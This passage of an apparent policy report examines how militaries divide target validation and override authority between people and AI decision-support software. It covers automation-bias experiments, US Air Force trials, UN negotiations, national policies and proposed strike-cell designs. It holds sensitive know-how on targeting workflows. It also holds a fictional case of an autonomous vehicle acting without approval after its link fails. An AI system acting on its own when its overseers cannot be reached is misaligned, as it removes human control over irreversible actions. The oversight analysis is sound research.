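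An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same experiments, reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. A study from National Intelligence University (2023) similarly found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms.

The Israeli result is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. It is hard to reconcile with the allegation that officers spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender flagged. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of such brief reviews were probably wrong. The conditions may also have differed, since researchers can reproduce a screen much more easily than months of pressure from superiors to produce targets.

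To judge whether people override machine advice well, researchers have to compare how often they reject wrong recommendations with how often they reject sound ones. A reviewer who rejected three recommendations in ten at random would look sceptical but would still approve 70% of the wrong ones. Researchers need to test the effect of explanations in the same way. An explanation can help by exposing a weak source, but one based on the old database entry for the Minab school could have made the strike look better justified.

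### Advice from a familiar teammate

Participants in most of these experiments had only just met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) instead had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in command exercises that included target validation. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After they answered, the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their answers, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and about half of the 30 ended up with their original answers.

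The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. Some cadets might have changed their minds without advice, and the experiment had no control group to test this. The second round of changes is still striking because the cadets followed an adviser that had just recommended the opposite. If commanders behave similarly, their decisions could depend on whether they hear first from the person who validated a target or the person who objects to it.

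### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has been testing software with working battle managers in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies and military programmers build tools while their intended users comment on them.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, describes the first trial. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools. Because everyone used the software second, practice may account for some of the improvement.

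The table combines figures from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| Trial in 2025 | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permissible | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
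| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Accuracy on par with people; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September | Plan courses of action | Under a minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | Best tools 97% viable, people 48% |

These results are a serious argument for relying on the software. If 97% of its plans are viable and only 48% of human plans are, someone who replaces its plan with their own will usually make matters worse. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research finding that people and AI working together do worse than the more capable of the two would alone. According to The War Zone, a pilot in an earlier test switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

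But recognising a bad plan is a different skill from writing a plan. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force told The War Zone that some of the options in DASH 2 were not viable. One was to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A battle manager who took 16 minutes to produce an option might still notice that mistake at once.

Operators would need time to examine the solutions, however. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid, and a person reading all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Operators would probably read only the top of the list, so they would be relying on the software's ranking as well as its solutions.

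The trials also tested a different kind of error from the one at Minab. A course of action is viable if it would work tactically, so even a plan to hit a school with a cruise missile can be viable.

Operators in DASH 3 came to trust the tools more as the trial went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. That trust is useful if operators can find what is wrong or missing in the outputs, but none of these accounts includes how often they rejected invalid advice.

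The Air Force's more recent trials leave the same gap. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that in May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the earlier events and asked operators to look for flaws in the tools' logic. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. This was a good opportunity to count how many operators rejected advice that the new rules forbade, but Henley gives no such figure.

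### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

None of these experiments had a second reviewer check the first one's decisions, or assigned target validation to one person and the power to veto attacks to another. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments as future work.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a team in a computer simulation, without human subjects. A simulated person and an AI jointly assess the proportionality of a cyber attack on an air defence network. The AI's authority grows with the person's trust and with their shared understanding of the situation, and shrinks with uncertainty. High uncertainty eventually made trust collapse, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. This result depends on equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose, so it may help designers explore a system but is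 not evidence of how officers behave.

There is somewhat more evidence on whether people should commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone experiment and both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first. In the drone experiment, most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, so judging first offers little protection to someone who is unsure. Judging first may still help, but these experiments had no comparison group that saw the machine's answer first.

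Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced over-trust in AI. They suggest that similar measures, such as a period of deliberation before the AI's answer appears, might help with life-and-death decisions. But Buçinca's participants were planning healthy meals, so the study did not test whether such measures work when people must decide quickly whether to approve a strike.

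*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but professional training evidently does not always stop people from deferring to a machine.

### What a second check can catch

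Probability theory can at least indicate how much a second reviewer might add. If two reviewers each miss a proportion *p* of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is *p* × *p*. For example, if each misses 10%, both would miss 1%.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because some wrong targets are harder to spot than others. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely their misses coincide. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same targets. The proportion that both miss is then:

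*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If the first reviewer misses a wrong target, the second has a 55% chance of missing it too, rather than 10%.

Reviewers also reject valid targets by mistake. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Each reviewer misses 10% of the wrong targets and rejects 5% of the valid ones, and either can stop an attack. For simplicity, the same correlation, *r*, applies to both kinds of mistake. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the experiments above estimates *r* for real targeting staff.

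| Review | Wrong targets approved, out of 50 | Valid targets rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 | About 48 |
| Two, independent | 0.5 | About 93 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.75 | About 70 |
| Two, correlation 1 | 5 | About 48 |

The first reviewer stops 45 wrong targets but also rejects 48 valid ones. An independent second reviewer stops another 4.5 wrong targets but rejects 45 more valid ones, or about ten for every wrong target stopped. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on the targets. Giving up ten valid attacks on empty storage sheds to avoid hitting one family home may be an easy choice, but the choice is much harder if the valid targets are rocket launchers about to fire on a town. A rejection can also be temporary, since staff can send the file back for better evidence.

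Correlation reduces the second reviewer's benefits and mistaken rejections in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays at about ten to one. However, the force gets half as much checking for the same staff and delay.

Two reviewers can do worse than one if each relies on the other. Suppose both become less careful and miss 20% of wrong targets instead of 10%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 12%, or six of the 50, compared with five for a single careful reviewer.

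### How shared data, screens and rank make reviewers err together

Shared data probably matters most. Reviewers who all relied on the old database entry for the Minab school would have made almost perfectly correlated mistakes, however independent they were otherwise. A less experienced reviewer with a recent satellite image would have added more than another expert with the same entry.

Shared screens can influence where people look as well as what they conclude. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment on fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches with the likeliest at the top. The experimenters shuffled the list without telling the examiners, who still spent more time on whichever print appeared at the top. Two targeting officers who open the same ranked list are likely to study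 the same entries closely and skim the rest.

The Air Force's May 2026 trial put tools from several companies behind one interface. This makes the software easier to use and lets the Air Force replace a weak tool. However, matching results from two tools that rely on the same data could look like independent confirmation unless the screen shows where each result came from.

Rank can also make reviewers' judgments less independent. If a colonel has already approved a target, the captain who reviews it next must consider the colonel's opinion along with the evidence. Lushenko notes that military leaders set norms that influence whether subordinates adopt AI, and that people sometimes trust a system because they have watched others use it. Lushenko's experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 measured attitudes rather than behaviour. The officers trusted AI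 more when it was used for non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control. An officer can hold that view and still hesitate to contradict a superior who has accepted the machine's answer.

In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection even when participants were alert. Fatigue can affect a whole shift at once, so a second reviewer at the end of the same night shift may be wrong for the same reason as the first and equally confident.

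## Rules that say who must validate and who must be able to intervene

The law of war leaves each force to decide who validates targets and who can override the system. More specific rules exist only in national policies and in proposals that states have not made binding.

The most detailed proposal came from a United Nations expert group that met from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The group decided by consensus, so any state could block a sentence.

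### Weapons whose targets people choose

The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, begins by characterising a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that can together "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator.

Sari points out that the word "select" is ambiguous. The crew of a Harpy choose a class of target, hostile radars, and the weapon then picks an individual radar. If choosing the class counts as selection, the Harpy does not select targets without human intervention, and hardly any real weapon would. If only picking the individual radar counts, the Harpy clearly does, but the definition leaves out most of what people contribute. Sari would rather define these weapons by how people and machine divide the work.

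Paragraph 1A of the June text dealt with weapons whose specific targets people choose. Paragraph 25 of the group's final report covered the same subject, and the chair recorded his understanding of it on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. He distinguished between cases where the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and cases where they have chosen only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack. A weapon used in the second way still counts as autonomous. The Harpy would therefore be covered, while the Bumblebee drone at Borysivka, whose crew picked out the warehouse, probably would not.

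The chair added that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. American policy relies more on intention. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon that Sari quotes covers weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The two tests could classify a drone differently if it can pick out vehicles by itself but its maker sells it as an aid to pilots.

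### Human control and the chain of command

Paragraph 12 of the June text concerned human judgement and control. The equivalent paragraph in the July draft report included four measures for putting them into practice. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this level of detail. Human Rights Watch (2026) also listed the paragraph among those states should keep.

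Responsibility, the subject of paragraph 18, seems to have been less controversial. In its March *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. In September a delegation praised the same principle and a requirement that the weapons operate within a responsible chain of human control and command.

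The chair came closest to addressing the division of roles when he explained a change to this wording. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, he said that the people who exercise control over a system may not be the same as those in the broader chain of command. The negotiators therefore knew that the person at the controls and the officer who ordered the attack could be different people, but the chair was only describing how forces work. His remark did not oblige a force to separate the two roles or to give the person at the controls the authority to refuse.

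### Legal assessment "by a human"

Paragraph 12A of the June text referred to legal assessment "by a human", which can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, people must decide every legal point on which an attack depends, so a weapon could never determine on its own that what it has found is a lawful target. On the looser reading, a person must assess the attack at some stage but may let the weapon apply that assessment to whatever it finds.

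The ICRC takes the strict view that legal determinations cannot be delegated to machines. The best argument for this is that IHL imposes its duties on people, who can be asked to justify a decision and punished for a bad one. If a weapon decided that a target was lawful, its users might have no justification except that they had trusted it.

Sari objects that a weapon that finds its own targets has to complete verification after launch. If he is right, supporters of the strict reading must either reject all such weapons or hold that the weapon's last step is not a legal assessment.

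The second option is more plausible than it may sound. The Harpy checks whether a signal matches one in its library, which is a factual question, and people settle the legal question before launch. A weapon that only compares signals could therefore satisfy both readings.

Fact and law are much harder to separate when a soldier may be surrendering, or when enemy troops have used a civilian bus and then returned it. A weapon that attacked either would in effect be deciding whether the law protected its target at that moment. The strict reading would forbid this, while the looser one might allow it if a person had approved the general rule for recognising targets.

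The ICRC's proposed additions to the rolling text would keep autonomous weapons out of most of these cases. In August, it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and to limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Earlier versions of the text contained the second limit, but it was gone by July. With both additions, the dispute over delegation would matter less, because the weapons would mostly be distinguishing tanks and radars from things that look like them.

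Neither reading would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people chose and approved that target. Requiring a human assessment does not ensure that the human has recent evidence or that anyone else can challenge the result.

### What states decided in September and November 2026

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). He had removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that weakening it further could endanger the whole package.

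American and Russian diplomats weakened it further the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. They removed wording that would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, as well as requirements for autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable. They also removed references to explainability and traceability, which would have helped investigators find out how a system had reached a targeting decision.

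The deleted review requirement was the closest the draft came to a duty to validate targets. The US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not answer the Post's questions, but there is a reasonable argument against the requirement. Read literally, it would have outlawed the Harpy, because nobody can review a radar that the weapon finds by itself an hour after launch. States that wanted to keep such weapons could have asked for an exception for military objectives by nature. Instead, the requirement was deleted even for weapons that could easily send a picture back to an operator.

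The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The final version still treats human judgement and control as necessary to comply with the law, but it is not binding. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

Those negotiations did not begin. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the convention's review conference in November initially backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, states promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

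CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. They could probably agree on stronger rules there, but those rules would bind the United States or Russia only if they chose to join.

### The American directive and its pending revision

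Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is a national policy that governs the US Department of Defense's own weapons. The department issued the current public version in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

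The directive is more specific about equipment. The operator's interface must be easy for trained people to understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further operator input.

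Clear feedback on the firing mode might have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003. The interface rules would have been less useful to the crew that shot down the Tornado, because that crew needed a second source of information more than a clearer display.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some defensive systems that operators supervise. This review can establish whether a type of weapon is reliable enough to use, but not whether a particular building is a school.

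The directive does not require the person who validates a target to be different from the person who can override the system. It refers to commanders and operators together, and Sari notes that it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. One officer could therefore choose the target, activate the weapon and be the only person able to stop it. The word "appropriate" lets the department apply one policy to both missile defences and drones, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a given level of human judgement was too low.

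These requirements may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need only an update, although people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress has legislated mainly to keep itself informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws are binding, but they assign duties to the defence secretary rather than to anyone involved in an attack.

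In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress went somewhat further on nuclear weapons, stating as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. Congress has not made a similar statement about conventional attacks, which are much more numerous.

### British and Turkish policy

The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operational limits beforehand.

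These two forms of involvement offer very different chances to intervene. A supervisor who sees civilians arrive can call off the attack, but someone who set the search area that morning may no longer be watching. The British policy allows either, depending on the context, so a commander has to decide which attacks need a supervisor.

At the September talks, the delegate of Türkiye, which manufactures the Kargu-2 and other drones, said that references to human judgement and control created no standards beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. He also understood one of the measures on human control to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

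This is close to the looser reading of paragraph 12A. It is a defensible interpretation of current law, since a crew firing an artillery shell cannot control it in flight either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a Harpy may still be searching long afterwards. The longer a weapon stays in the air, the more likely the facts behind the original authorisation are to have changed.

### Whom each text makes responsible

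The table compares these texts by their legal status and by the people they address.

| Text | Status | Whom it addresses | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding law | People who plan or decide on attacks; nobody in particular for cancellation | Verify targets; cancel or suspend when a mistake becomes apparent |
| US defence authorisation acts | Binding US law | The defence secretary | Report changes of policy and the deployment of weapons |
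| Directive 3000.09 | National policy | Commanders, operators, designers and senior officials | Exercise appropriate judgement; provide usable controls; review weapons |
| British policy of 2022 | National policy | The armed forces generally | Ensure human involvement that suits the context |
| UN group's final report | Non-binding | Military personnel within a human chain of command | Exercise judgement and control |
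| ICRC additions | Proposal | States | Ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons; limit the others to military objectives by nature |

Texts that require more of the people involved in an attack tend to have less legal force. None of the texts requires a second person to check the first, and only the American directive describes in any detail the controls an operator must have.

This omission has some justification. A treaty that required two people for every attack would be impossible for an infantry section to follow and dangerous for a ship under missile attack. States also organise their forces differently. But these reasons apply much less to a planned strike on a fixed building, for which NATO doctrine already provides several reviewers. A rule limited to such strikes would be practicable, but no state seems to have proposed one at the UN talks.

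### The gap for decision-support systems

The UN report and the American directive cover weapons, so they leave out the Gospel, Lavender and Maven, the software that has attracted the most criticism in Gaza and Iran. These programs help people find targets but do not "engage" them. Sari explains that an autonomous weapon counts as a weapon under the law of armed conflict and must comply with the rules on weapons, including Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state could argue that a program for sorting intelligence is none of these.

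Under this division, an American drone that selects its own targets must give its operator clear feedback on its status. The directive does not require targeting software at headquarters to show a planner that a record is years old, although the planner's mistake can kill just as many people. Blanchard and Bruun's distinction between the direct danger of an autonomous weapon and the indirect danger of decision support explains why states treat them differently. But the indirect danger is smaller only if the person between the software and the strike checks the software's output.

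Using the two kinds of system together could also take an attack outside the UN definition. Suppose software produces a list of 100 vehicles, an officer approves the list in a few minutes, and drones then attack only those vehicles. The drones may not count as autonomous weapons, because they are striking a specific group of targets that people have nominally chosen. The software does not count either, because it applies no force. One answer is the chair's explanation that personnel must "themselves" have determined the group. A state that applied this word strictly would have to examine what the officer did in those few minutes.

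Defenders of the narrower scope can reply that Article 57 already binds the officer, and that a broad definition would include maps, weather forecasts and ordinary databases. The second point is a good reason not to call decision-support systems weapons, but it doesn't justify leaving the checking of their output unregulated. A rule could apply whenever a person relies on any type of software to nominate a target.

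The moratorium Human Rights Watch requested in its June 2026 briefing would cover these systems, but states are very unlikely to accept it soon. Even in a non-binding report on autonomous weapons, the expert group could not keep a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI.

### Whether a supplier may restrict military use

Suppliers can also try to limit what armed forces do with their products. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The argument for the Pentagon is that the law and the chain of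 command should decide how a force fights, because a contractor does not answer for the outcome and its restrictions could interfere with a lawful operation. Anthropic's side of the argument is that a company should be free to refuse work it considers its product unsuitable for, without the government punishing it. The ban on autonomous warfare would still have left most of the decision-support gap open. IANS cites a Washington Post report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and helping people find targets is not obviously autonomous warfare. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence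 secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

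## Proposals for dividing the roles in human-machine teams

No binding rule requires armed forces to assign target validation and override to different people, so a force that wants to separate them has to design the arrangement itself. Many of the ways researchers have proposed to divide work between people and machines start from meaningful human control, the idea that people should understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to exercise real control. The British organisation Article 36 began promoting the phrase in 2013, and diplomats could agree on it partly because it was vague. Anyone designing a strike cell has to specify who checks a target and who can stop the attack.

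### Tasks that shift between people and machines

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design in which the division of tasks changes with the circumstances. People make every "moral decision", meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does, but may not make one itself.

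People can control a machine in advance or when a problem arises. They have more time to think beforehand but know more about the situation once the problem arises, so Van Diggelen and colleagues combine the two approaches. In one example, a drone surveys an area by itself until the person monitoring it notices civilians and takes over. In another, that person forbids low flights over civilians before launch. Other versions have several people set the limits, or add a final human decision just before the machine acts.

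The weak point is the handover from machine to human. If a machine suddenly passes a hard decision to someone who lacks the time or information to make it, that person may be blamed for a situation they never controlled.

Eight soldiers tried a version of this design in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a rescue mission with robots. Several said control was important but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight. The robots were unarmed and nobody measured targeting errors, so the exercise is better evidence about workload than about safety.

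### Three jobs reserved for people

A stricter design gives people three jobs that machines may not take over. They act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, they answer for any crime, and they make the moral decision to take a life. The design then grades human control into five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
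3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set earlier.

The default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level 3 might suit planned targets, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences that only shoot down incoming shells and missiles. Level 5 is unacceptable unless people restrict the area and time so tightly that they are still choosing the target. That limit would probably rule out long searches by a Harpy.

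The exceptions fit the Patriot evidence, since supervision by veto worked best against ballistic missiles. States failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026 and are unlikely to agree on a list of exceptions soon, but a single force could adopt the levels as its own policy. A bigger weakness is that one overworked operator could hold all three jobs, and would then be checking their own decisions and taking the blame for them.

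### Judgement moved into the settings

Michael Santoro, a management professor, would remove operators from most individual targeting decisions. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van, and who must judge any white van they see by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress, he considers that a poor basis for killing someone.

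Any method of targeting will miss some threats and mistake some civilians for threats. Santoro wants commanders and policymakers to decide before deployment how to balance these errors. Operators would then monitor the system's performance and step in if its attacks drifted from the expected pattern. He responds to the objection that war is too unpredictable for this by arguing that a person under extreme time pressure would probably also fail in a situation too novel for a well-trained model.

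His argument is persuasive when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". But an override is most useful when a person knows something the system does not. One wrong building among 1,000 targets, such as the school in Minab, would not look like drift to someone monitoring performance. The legal duty to cancel also applies to each attack, however well the system performs on average. Careful settings can reduce the number of mistakes that reach people, but people still have to check individual targets.

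### Command by intent

In mission command, which many Western armies practise, a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to machines. They argue that constant supervision wastes the benefits of autonomy and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

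A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. Aircraft cannot reach a badly wounded soldier, so a commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend a response. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after the message arrives.

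Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. The same behaviour would be alarming in a strike, which cannot be undone. The order was also ambiguous, because it required the vehicle to notify the commander but did not specify whether to wait for an answer. Orders for a strike would need to specify what the weapon does if the link fails, and for most targets it should hold fire.

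The table compares the four designs as they would apply to targeting.

| Design | Who validates | Who can override | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting tasks | People, in advance or at the time | Whoever is monitoring the machine | Someone to notice the problem, and a handover with enough time |
| Three human jobs | A person, by default | The operator | Agreed exceptions and a manageable workload |
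| Settings and monitoring | The system, within settings that people choose | Monitors, mainly when performance drifts | Realistic tests and reliable data on errors |
| Command by intent | The commander sets limits and the system applies them | The commander, while the link works | Clear limits and a safe default if the link fails |

None of the four requires the validator and the person with override authority to be different people.

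### Practical measures for any of the designs

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects 54 sets of practices from 49 contributors, including specialists in law, engineering and military affairs. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand what a system is likely to do, to deliberate in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. By this standard, the Dutch red card holder at Hawija could act but did not understand enough about the strike.

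Several of the toolkit's practices apply directly to a strike cell. Designers can have the screen show which data points led the software to select a target. Commanders can slow the pace of attacks, which the toolkit calls "tactical patience", and have several operators review a targeting decision. Operators need a way to override or switch off the system manually. The toolkit also recommends logging the targeting process, recording malfunctions in something like an aircraft's black box, and commissioning independent audits instead of relying on a supplier's claims.

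These suggestions are mostly sensible, but they come from surveys, interviews and workshops rather than trials. Hepworth and Assaad contributed to the toolkit, so it is not entirely independent support for their ideas. It also leaves open whether the several operators should look at different evidence, which they would need to do to avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

### A strike cell with five roles

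The imaginary strike cell below plans attacks on fixed targets. The table leaves out the aircrew, who still have to identify the target positively.

| Role | Evidence | Time | Power | Record | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer, an analyst using the software | The software's output, its sources and their dates | No quota to meet | Forward or discard | Sources, reasons and discarded targets | Must pass them on |
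| Validator | Raw intelligence and a current source the software did not use | 20 minutes on average | Accept, reject or send back | What each source showed | May resolve one with new evidence |
| Approver | The validated file, legal advice and a harm estimate | Until launch | Approve, refuse or delay | Reasons for the decision | May set one aside only if the veto holder agrees |
| Veto holder | Raw intelligence and any live video | From validation until the attack is irreversible | Stop or suspend, but never order, an attack | Every veto, and every target allowed despite a warning | Must agree before the approver sets one aside |
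| Auditor | Full logs, strike footage and a random sample of decisions | Within days of the strike | Suspend a tool or a type of nomination | Error rates, shared with the cell | Reviews every one set aside |

To resolve a warning that a record is old, a validator finds recent evidence. An approver who sets the warning aside goes ahead without that evidence, as commanders reportedly did at Minab.

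Suppose the software nominates an old telephone exchange as a militia command post, with a warning that nobody has confirmed the building's use in four years. The approver wants to destroy the building at two in the morning in an opening attack. The analyst finds that the nomination relies on one informant and forwards it with the warning attached.

The validator opens a commercial satellite image from the previous week. It shows a new aerial on the roof, which could belong to a command post, and a new ramp at the entrance, which could belong to a clinic. After 20 minutes the validator still cannot tell which the building is and asks for drone video, but no drone is available until morning.

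The approver proposes setting the warning aside. The veto holder asks what the force would lose by waiting. The building cannot move, and no intelligence suggests that the militia will need it that night. The veto holder refuses, so the exchange comes off the list while the other strikes go ahead.

In the morning, the drone films patients arriving. The validator rejects the target and corrects the database entry so that nobody else nominates the building from the old record. If the drone had filmed militia officers coming and going, the veto would have given them an extra night to direct their forces. The auditor should also record the consequences of such delays, or the cell won't learn whether its vetoes are too cautious.

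The other designs might also have stopped this strike. With Santoro's approach, commanders could have programmed the software to nominate only buildings that someone had confirmed within the past year. In the shifting-task design, the software might have detected the ramp and referred the building to a person. Under command by intent, the orders could have listed old evidence as a reason to report back. But each of these safeguards depends on someone having anticipated the problem, whereas the veto holder only had to see that the evidence was weak and that the attack could wait.

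### How many people the checks would take

If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and a validator spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts without breaks. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish the list in less than six hours.

A headquarters with too few validators can limit the number of targets it sends them instead of shortening each check. One validator can check 24 targets in a shift, so a cell with ten validators can properly check 240 a day. The software should forward no more than that, with the most important targets first. At this rate, checking the roughly 430 targets a day that the IDF says it struck early in the Gaza war would have taken 18 validator shifts a day, plus more for any targets that validators rejected.

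The approver may be a tighter bottleneck. If half of the 1,000 targets pass validation and each approval takes three minutes, one approver would need 25 hours a day. The force would have to attack fewer targets or appoint more approvers, which may mean delegating the decision to more junior officers.

If the veto holder rechecked every target, the work would take 84 shifts instead of 42. If only 100 targets carry warnings, checking just those would take about 33 hours, or five shifts, but it would miss errors that trigger no warning, which may be the most dangerous kind. Adding a random 50 of the other targets would bring the total to 50 hours, or seven shifts. This would not catch every hidden error, but it would let the cell estimate how many it was missing.

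### Whether a separate veto weakens command

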